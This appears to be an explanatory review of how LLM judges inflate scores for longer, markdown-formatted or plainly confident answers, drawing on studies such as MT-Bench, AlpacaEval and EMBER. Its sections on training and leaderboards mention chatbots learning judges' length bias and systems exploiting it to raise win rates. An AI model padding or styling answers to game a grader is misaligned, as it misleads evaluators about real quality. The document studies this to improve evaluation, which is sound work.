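# Score inflation in LLM judges: longer answers, more confident answers, and the case for deterministic metrics

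## What is an LLM judge, and when is its score inflated?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that grades the output of another language model. It receives a task and an answer and returns a score or a verdict. Researchers use LLM judges to rank models, companies to check whether a new version is better than the old one, and developers to supply a training signal. All of these uses need a score that rises when the answers improve, and only then. But a judge's score can also rise because the answers are longer or sound more confident, even if they are no better.

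### Why models came to grade models

People can grade open-ended text, but they are slow and expensive. The older automatic substitutes, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. This works passably for translation, where good translations of a sentence resemble each other, but badly for a request such as "write an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii", where two excellent posts may have hardly a phrase in common. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM judges as an answer to this weakness.

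*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of the idea. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to maths. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, against 50% for chance. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for chance. Agreement was about 70% when the two models were closely matched, as a draft and its revision usually are, and close to 100% when one model was much better.

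The headline agreement figure has held up, but it overstates how well the judges perform. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench data, including several models released in 2026, and found agreement between 79% and 85%. They also computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is how often the judge's verdict matched the human one, and p_e is how often the two would match by luck alone. Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Part of the drop probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out and kappa seems to include. For a two-way choice without ties, 85% agreement would mean a kappa near 0.7.

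Their results on JudgeBench are more informative because its 350 items are labeled for objective correctness instead of preference. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge can match people's preferences and still be poor at spotting false answers.

LLM judges have still become common. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. They found LLM judges in under 1% of the papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, more than used human evaluation (43%). Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against human ratings.

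### What the judge sees

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the procedure as E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C). The model receives the material to be graded, x, joined to a context, C, that holds the instructions, and the evaluation, E, is read from the text it generates. The model receives the length, tone and formatting of x together with its claims, so any of them can change the score.

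In pointwise judging, x is a single answer and E is a mark, such as a score from 1 to 10 or a plain "correct" or "incorrect". In pairwise judging, x is two answers to the same question and E names the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise verdicts show small differences that a ten-point scale obscures, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 20 systems make 190 pairs. The verdicts also depend on which answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

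*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides C into the original query, the judging protocol and optional extras such as a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer. For example, the pairwise prompt from the MT-Bench work instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format, and warns against letting the length of the answers influence the result. The pointwise prompt from the same paper lists the same six qualities, including level of detail, but omits the warning about length.

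An LLM judge can be much more accurate when C contains a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge two answers, $115 and $295, to a problem about the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and gave the working as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295, but it got 280 when it solved the problem without seeing the two answers. Over ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand. So GPT-4 could often solve the problem itself but was misled by the wrong answer it was judging.

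Newer models still judge more accurately when they have a reference answer. Chen and colleagues asked judges whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the right answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 60% of the time without a reference and 89% with one, and GPT-5.2 went from 71% to 82%. A judge that is given the task and the response to grade, but no correct answer to compare it with, is a *reference-free judge*. These judges do much of the grading of blog posts and advice, which have no single correct answer.

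### Reflection loops and deterministic metrics

One popular way to improve a model's answers is to have it criticise and rewrite them. This is a *reflection loop*, and Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, give a compact version in which a single model plays every part. One of their examples is a request for code that adds up the numbers from 1 to N:

1. The model writes a draft, a function that steps through the numbers and adds them one at a time.
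2. The same model, under a different prompt, comments on the draft: this is slow, and the formula N(N+1)/2 would do the job.
3. The model receives the task, the draft and the comment, and writes a new function that uses the formula.
4. The loop returns to step 2 with the new version. It stops when the feedback signals that no more work is needed, or after a set number of rounds (at most four in their experiments).

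Those steps don't establish that the last version is better than the first. Somebody has to score both, and one option is a *deterministic metric*, in which fixed code always gives the same output the same score. The simplest is exact match, which compares the answer to the bookshop sum with the string "280" and returns right or wrong. A unit test runs code on a known case, here by calling the function with 100 and checking that it returns 5050. A word-count check splits a reply at the spaces, counts the pieces and fails any reply over, say, 50 words.

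The unit test would show no gain for the loop above, because both functions return 5050 and the test doesn't measure the improvement in speed. Another of the *Self-Refine* examples is harder to check. A user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model's first reply is a bland line about socialising and staying active. After feedback, it writes a longer reply that mentions reflexes and hand-eye coordination and asks whether the user has played before. The second reply is probably better, but word count is the only one of these three metrics that applies to it. People often use an LLM judge to decide whether a reply is more engaging. If that judge also rewards length itself, the second reply can score higher for reasons unrelated to engagement.

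### Score inflation

The phrase is older than language models. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard professor who studies school testing, used it in an interview with the Harvard Graduate School of Education for "increases in scores far larger than real improvements in student learning". The same definition works here. *Score inflation* is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in the quality that the score is meant to measure. If q is the true quality of a system's answers and s is the judge's average score on the same scale, then the inflation in going from version A to version B is

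(s_B − s_A) − (q_B − q_A).

A judge can be wrong and still have zero inflation, because inflation here refers to changes in scores. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) uses the term *overrating* for judges of search results whose labels are higher than the human ones. Overrating alone doesn't produce a false gain.

Random error averages out with enough data, so it doesn't inflate a score. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) models each score as a sum, X = μ + α + β + γ + ε. Here μ is the average score a whole panel of judges would give the system, α is the difficulty of the particular task, β is the chance variation in the particular answer, γ is the judge's fixed offset from the panel, and ε is leftover noise. Averaging over more tasks shrinks α, β and ε towards zero but leaves γ unchanged.

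Such offsets can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human markers on essays scored from 0 to 1000, and the judges ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, one judge gave an average faithfulness score of 0.898 and another gave 0.823 for the same outputs. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge.

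Still, a constant offset cancels when one judge scores both systems, but an offset that differs between them does not. In a hypothetical example, System A writes first drafts that average 100 words and deserve 7.2 out of 10. System B revises them to an average of 300 words and makes them slightly worse, at 7.0.

| | A: drafts, 100 words | B: revisions, 300 words | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7.2 | 7.0 | −0.2 |
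| Judge that adds 1 point to everything | 8.2 | 8.0 | −0.2 |
| Judge that adds 0.2 per 100 words | 7.4 | 7.6 | +0.2 |
| Judge that does both | 8.4 | 8.6 | +0.2 |

The generous judge's scores are off by a full point, but it gets the difference between the systems exactly right. The length-following judge is never off by more than 0.6, but it picks the wrong system, with an inflation of 0.4. Suppose each answer's score also has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 answers from each system, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.14, so the comparison is unreliable under any of these judges. With 10,000 answers from each, the standard error falls to 0.014. The generous judge then reliably detects the small decline, while the length-following judge shows a false improvement of 0.2, give or take 0.03. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM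 Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of leaderboards, that more comparisons only narrow the interval around a biased estimate. The same arithmetic applies to a judge that favors confident phrases instead of longer answers.

With yes-or-no grading, a judge that is equally generous to every system can make a real gain look smaller. *Judging the Judges* (2024) assumes that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise marks the answer "correct" with probability P_+. A system with true accuracy a then gets a pass rate of P_c·a + (1 − P_c)·P_+. For Llama 2 70B as a judge, the estimates were P_c = 0.66 and P_+ = 0.99. With those values, systems with true accuracies of 60% and 70% get pass rates of about 73% and 80%. Both rates are too high, and the gap shrinks from ten points to under seven. This holds only while P_+ is the same for both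 systems. If longer or more confident answers raise P_+, a system that gives them can score higher without being more accurate.

A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, which removes the constant offset but not the style bias. Katoch and colleagues model the chance that A beats B as a logistic function of the difference in ability plus terms for position and the difference in length. Swapping the order of the answers reverses the position term, so running both orders roughly cancels it. The length term remains because the same answer is longer in both orders.

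Automated metrics had this problem before LLM judges became common. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) argues that a "measuring stick should not change length depending on the measured object." It examines XCOMET, a neural metric for translation that tracks human ratings well overall. For Chinese to English, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to a human rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst (closer to zero is better). As a result, the worst system ranked 12th by XCOMET instead of 15th.

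LLM judges differ in more than how generously they score. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer MT-Bench and then grade one another. If the judges differed only by constants, the gap between any two contestants would be the same under every judge. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Gemini 3 Flash 2.7 points above the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, while Qwen scored the two equally. Three different models took first place across the five judges. Zhu and colleagues read the Qwen result as consistent with a preference for its own output. It looks at least as much like a weak judge that can't tell the contestants apart, since Qwen scored all five between 7.87 and 8.02. Averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as overrating long answers.

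### Who is affected

Benchmark builders are the most exposed, because a ranking consists entirely of comparisons. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly picked one judge at random to score everything, its top model differed from the panel's in 51% of the draws. A style bias also disadvantages developers whose models write tersely, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias towards length differs between families of judges.

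Constant offsets also matter when teams decide releases on judge scores. Under a rule such as "ship if the average is above 8", the offset doesn't cancel because the score isn't compared with another system's. It also doesn't cancel if the team changes its judge between versions. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that estimates each judge's leniency and subtracts it, found that some judges differed by about a third of the full range of model ability. Few teams seem to rely on a judge alone, though. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed deployed AI agents and found that 74% depended primarily on human evaluation, with LLM judges as a complement.

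When developers train a chatbot on judge scores, it learns the judge's bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that judges now help to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. If adding 200 words reliably raises an answer's score by 0.4 points, training will push the chatbot to write longer answers.

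## Do judges score longer answers higher?

Many judges score longer answers higher, but the effect varies widely. Some pick the longer of two equivalent answers far more often, while others show no clear preference. On some tasks, such as machine translation, judges tend to favor shorter text. It is hard to say how much of this preference for length is a mistake, because longer answers often contain more useful material and human raters tend to prefer them too.

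### Early experiments

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and put the rephrased copy in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each chose the padded answer over the original in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). All three judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

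Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 also favors longer answers, at least on creative writing, though its earlier result had suggested that stronger models might not. They generated 100 answers to each of three writing prompts with a small open model, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large.

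The longer blog posts may simply have been better, though, so they also compared GPT-4 with people, using an existing set of human choices between two chatbot conversations. Their measure of bias is

P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer).

The measured bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. But an unbiased judge can also get a positive value if the human choices contain mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, people pick the better answer 80% of the time, and the judge is always right. People then choose the shorter answer in 38% of pairs, and the judge disagrees with the 37% of those choices that are mistakes. It disagrees with only 10% of their choices of the longer answer, so its measured bias is 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27, not far below GPT-4's.

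The most quoted result comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the instruction given to the models being tested. The baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons with its own standard answers when asked for as much detail as possible, but 22.9% when asked to be concise while still giving all the necessary information. Under the standard prompt, Claude 2.1 scored 15.7% and an older version of GPT-4 scored 15.8%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its score to 24.4%.

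A benchmark whose scores change this much with one line of the prompt is easy to game. But the experiment doesn't isolate length, because a model asked for detail also changes the content of its answers. The same limitation applies to a test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the researchers told AI debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. A GPT-4 Turbo judge rated the debaters higher as the word count rose.

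### The same content at two lengths

*Judging the Judges*, the 2026 study by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, comes closer to isolating length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer to each of 50 questions on maths, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. It also wrote an expanded version, with instructions to elaborate without adding facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178, or 2.8 times as many. Five judges then compared each pair. Since the content was supposed to be the same, the right verdict was a tie, and Soumik measured the departure from it as

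b = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer).

The score runs from −1 to +1. A judge gets zero if it always declares a tie or splits its verdicts evenly between longer and shorter answers. A score of +0.44 means the longer answer won 22 more of the 50 pairs than the shorter one did.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Picks the complete answer over a cut one | Bias towards markdown |
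|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on each bias score can be as large as ±0.28, though it is smaller for a judge that declares many ties. The results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well outside that range. Claude's apparent preference for short answers is a net difference of six pairs and could be due to chance. It also depended on the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, Claude's score moved to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26.

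The pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the intended expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was the unpadded base answer.

The third column of the table comes from a second test, which checks whether judges notice missing content. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. All five judges nearly always chose the complete version. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply ignore length or mark long answers down. The result is not very informative about Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer text would score 100%. Soumik concludes in the abstract that the preference for expanded answers isn't just about length, but the result doesn't support that conclusion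 for these three judges.

### Formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. Soumik had the judges compare the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold text, and ran each pair in both orders. The bias towards markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To check whether markdown really is easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer each went through 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so neither version was clearly better. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two people are a very small sample, and one of them ran the study, but the margin of error on the 57% figure is about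 13 points, much less than the gap between these readers and the Gemini models.

The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for maths questions. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favored prose (−0.45). Some of the effect on technical questions may be legitimate, since a list of steps can make a derivation easier to follow.

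Chatbots often put more headings and lists in their longer answers, so a judge that seems to reward length may partly be rewarding the formatting. A judge can also have one preference without the other, as with Claude Sonnet 4, which strongly favored markdown but showed no clear preference for length.

### Length or information?

Most long answers aren't padded copies of short ones. They contain more examples, more caveats and more steps, and a judge that rewards these may be doing its job. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that this accounts for most of the apparent length bias. They assume that the quality a judge perceives in a response z to an instruction x has two parts:

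Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x).

D (desirability) covers correctness, consistency and absence of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. H (information mass) tends to rise with length. It is measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of content in the response that the instruction doesn't already determine.

They tested the two parts separately, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, and found that it favored longer answers when the length came from added content rather than crude padding. Pasting a response three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the result lost to the original more often than it won. Responses full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than the originals. But when they asked only for a comprehensive answer, the result beat the standard answer, which beat a concise one.

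A second experiment, by Hu and colleagues, compared answers of similar length. They built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each response with a reference from the same band. They also collected human votes on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca. The table gives GPT-4's win rates under three prompts.

| Prompt asks for | Judge, usual reference | People, usual reference | Judge, matched length | People, matched length |
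|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concise answer | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| A detailed answer | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| A detailed, relevant and logical answer | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Matching the lengths cut the gap between the best and worst prompts from 54 points to 29 in the judge's scores, and from 56 to 29 in human scores. Nearly half of each gap therefore came from differences in length, or from the content that came with them. With the usual reference, the judge scored all three kinds of answer higher than people did, and the difference was largest for concise answers. If the judge favored length too much, we would expect the opposite. A large swing between concise and detailed prompts, like the one in AlpacaEval, is therefore not enough to show that a judge rewards length more than people do.

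The information explanation is incomplete because entropy doesn't distinguish useful content from useless content, or true statements from false ones, and a judge may not either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges on statements of known quality, some with an extra clause that sounded authoritative but had no content. The judges tended to mark down obvious filler but could favor statements with the empty clause. The paper concludes that the bias concerns "apparent substance, not raw length". Not every judge showed this bias, and one Claude Haiku model slightly disfavored the elaborated versions. Some of the effect may come from the clause's authoritative tone.

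This would explain results that otherwise seem to conflict. GPT-4 mostly didn't reward the doubled lists and triple copies, because repetition is easy to spot. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro did reward Soumik's expansions, which were fluent and looked like explanation. If this explanation is right, tests that lengthen answers only by repetition will miss much of the problem. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test suite for judges in several languages, tests for length bias by adding repeated sentences to an answer, so a judge could pass and still reward empty elaboration.

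Judges can also prefer the more informative answer when it is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined models that compare two answers about an image. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was worse in half of them, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Always choosing the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would have scored 68% on the original set and 50% on the balanced one, where the judges did only slightly better.

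Long reports give a judge more chances to make this mistake. Chen and colleagues describe a response of about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) to a computational chemistry question. The user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst without knowing which way the molecule was facing. The response covered the software and its syntax at length but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

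For some questions, even true and relevant additions have little value. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts that need only a brief reply, such as a request for a capital city or a one-line command. For each prompt they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is correct, clear and sufficient. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a judge that prefers three paragraphs about Canberra to the city's name alone is rewarding information the user didn't request. They also cite an experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) on maths problems whose answers already appeared in the question. GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

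### Do people have the same preference?

Judges scored longer answers higher in most of the studies that checked. People favored longer replies in the conversation data that Saito and colleagues used. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that answer length correlates strongly with win rate in the MT-Bench votes, for both human voters and GPT-4.

The largest comparison, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), covers ten Indian languages. GPT-4 and three native speakers judged each of its 21,690 pairs of answers. Both GPT-4 and the native speakers slightly preferred the longer answer, the native speakers slightly more so. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened for both when the difference exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish.

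The makers of AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected, partly because people also prefer longer answers. They began correcting for it after the benchmark became a public leaderboard, because AI systems could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that Dubois and colleagues thought would not work on people. Their data give this some support. Adjusting the win rates for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than those users did, though the evidence isn't strong, since the p-value for the improvement was 0.07.

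A judge that favors longer answers exactly as much as users do is accurate if its score is meant to predict which answer users will choose. But if the score is meant to measure correctness, a longer answer that is no more correct gets an inflated score, no matter how many people prefer it.

### Newer judges and other tasks

Soumik ran his experiments between April and June 2025, so they don't cover the models that many teams now use as judges. Norman and colleagues ran the broadest test with newer models, and their 21 judges included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, every judge had a length bias below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005.

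At least part of the difference comes from the method, because the 21 judges also included Llama 3.3 70B, which scored +0.44 on Soumik's pairs. Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers and a different formula, and their numbers aren't on the same scale as Soumik's. The difference therefore doesn't show that newer models have fixed the problem. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalizing from their results, because they used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length.

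*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026) found that length had a large effect on how judges compared summaries. The researchers had models summarize 200 articles to a set word count. The models often missed it, and one, GLM-4.5-Air, came within 10% of the target on only 7% of its first drafts. When four judges compared the drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The researchers then made the models redraft until they met the target, with a limit of 100 attempts per article, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to about 57%. Length, or something that came with it, therefore explains much of the original preference. In a short summary, 14 words can hold an extra fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judges were rewarding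 padding or coverage.

How a judge grades also affects whether it prefers longer answers. Saito and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 favored shorter summaries when it rated faithfulness and coverage. The effect was strong only when GPT-4 graded one summary at a time. A judge looking for errors may mark down a longer summary because it makes more claims that could be unfaithful to the article.

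The reversal is clearest in translation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied leading metrics that grade a translation without a reference, including both LLM judges and purpose-trained models, across ten language pairs. The metrics predicted more errors as translations grew longer, even when the text had no errors. Among several translations of similar quality, they scored the shorter ones higher. Here too, a longer text gives the grader more places to flag a possible mistake. Extra words are also less likely to improve a translation, since the source text determines what it should contain.

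Length can also affect a judge's accuracy, apart from any preference for long or short answers. Chen and colleagues divided the outputs in each of their datasets into quarters by length and measured the accuracy of four strong judges on each quarter. Accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys and long chains of reasoning, but not on creative writing, where some judges did better on the longer pieces. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) found a significant verbosity bias in models that compare spoken answers.

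These differences make it unsafe to reuse a correction from another judge or task. A fixed penalty per word that suits Llama's verdicts on chatbot answers would worsen a translation judge's existing bias.

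## Do judges score confident answers higher?

Judges usually score an answer lower when it expresses doubt, even if the answer is correct. In the most thorough experiment on the question, adding "I am certain" to a plain answer also usually lowered its score slightly, so the plain answer did best. Some judges do favor an assertive tone or a high confidence rating, but researchers have tested this mostly on small or old models.

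### Three ways to sound confident

A model can sound confident by leaving doubt out, as in "It's Nouakchott" when asked for the capital of Mauritania. It can also add a *strengthener*, a phrase that expresses certainty, as in "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", or attach a number, as in "Nouakchott. Confidence: 9". A *hedge*, which some papers call a weakener, expresses doubt, as in "I'm not sure".

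People take plain statements as a sign of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard trivia questions about capital cities and only the first few words of an AI's reply, then asked them whether they would rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time, whether the reply began with an expression of certainty or a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

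Some experiments use plain answers, with no hedges or strengtheners, as their "confident" ones. If a judge scores these higher than hedged answers, it could be rewarding certainty or penalizing doubt. To distinguish the two, experiments need a third version of each answer with a strengthener such as "definitely".

### The EMBER benchmark

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark with all three versions. The researchers took the 20 strengtheners and 20 hedges that language models produce most often and had GPT-4o work them into existing answers without changing the content. They then checked the results by hand.

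The question-answering part contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. Human graders had already marked each one right or wrong. The judges received the question, the answer and a reference answer, and labeled the answer correct or incorrect. The table covers the 1,000 answers from GPT-4, of which 844 were correct. It gives each judge's *true-positive rate*, the share of correct answers it labeled correct, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it labeled correct.

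| Judge | Correct accepted: plain | Strengthened | Hedged | Wrong accepted: plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

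Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when hedges were added to them. It also rejected many more of the wrong ones, because it had become more likely to call any answer incorrect. A test with only wrong answers would have made this look like an improvement. Strengtheners had a similar but much weaker effect on four of the five judges. Both kinds of phrase make an answer longer, so a preference for length can't explain the extra rejections.

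At these rates, hedging would greatly lower a model's score. If 844 of its 1,000 answers were correct, GPT-4o would pass 81% of the 1,000 when they were plain and 64% when they were hedged. Llama-3-8B would pass 88% of the plain answers and 42% of the hedged ones. The judges were also given the reference answer, so they only needed to compare it with the answer they were grading.

The paper reports that larger models were less sensitive to these phrases. The two Llama models clearly fit this pattern, as the smaller lost 47 points on correct answers and the larger lost 3. The OpenAI judges fit it less well. GPT-4o lost 19 points, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 5 and GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. GPT-4o did better on the Bing answers, where it lost about 7 points.

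Human graders were about as accurate on hedged answers as on plain ones. Nine people who had the reference answers graded 100 of the items, with three people for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on strengthened ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. Accuracy on the GPT-4 answers, calculated the same way, fell from 91% to 76% for GPT-4o and from 87% to 54% for Llama-3-8B. The human sample is small enough to miss a shift of a few points, but it would probably have shown one of 15. Some of the penalty might still be reasonable, because about 15% of the hedges were "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer". A strict grader could take these as a refusal to answer, even with the right name in the same sentence, although the human graders didn't.

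### Choosing between two answers

The second part of EMBER has 823 items, each with an instruction, a correct response and an incorrect one. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct response without a reference. The researchers varied the phrases in both responses.

| Correct response | Incorrect response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 88.5% | 93.3% |
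| Strengthened | Plain | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 72.0% | 88.3% |
| Plain | Strengthened | 84.1% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Hedged | Hedged | 78.9% | 87.2% | 93.1% |

The table gives the share of verdicts in which the judge picked the correct response. All five judges in the study preferred plain responses to strengthened ones and strengthened ones to hedged ones, so adding a strengthener to the wrong response helped them choose the correct one. They may have preferred plain responses to strengthened ones partly because the added phrases can be clumsy, as in the claim that five seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds. When both responses contained hedges, accuracy returned almost to its original level because the penalty applied to both.

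The size of the penalty also depends on the task. Hedges barely affected Llama-3-70B when it had a reference answer, but it lost 16.5 points without one. GPT-4o lost 19 points with a reference and 5 without. A single test therefore can't show that a judge is free of this bias.

The penalty can also reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons when neither used these phrases. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's outputs, it won only 22.8%.

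### Reward models

Zhou and colleagues found a similar order of preference in an earlier test of a reward model, the type of model used to train chatbots. They used an open model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies in different styles to questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for strengthened ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The test was crude, because the replies seem to have consisted of opening words such as "I think it's", with no city named. The model is also small and old by current standards.

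Zhou and colleagues traced the preference to the human choices used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so people showed no preference for added certainty. The difference for hedges is small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Still, these people were picking the response they preferred, while EMBER's graders were checking answers against a key. People may dislike hedges when choosing freely but ignore them when marking answers right or wrong.

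Confidence numbers gave a different result from strengtheners. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set in which one response in each pair is known to be better. They added a line with a random confidence number, such as "Confidence: 8", to each response and told the reward models what the scale meant. They then had the models compare two copies of the same response, one with a high number (7 to 10) and one with a low number (0 to 3).

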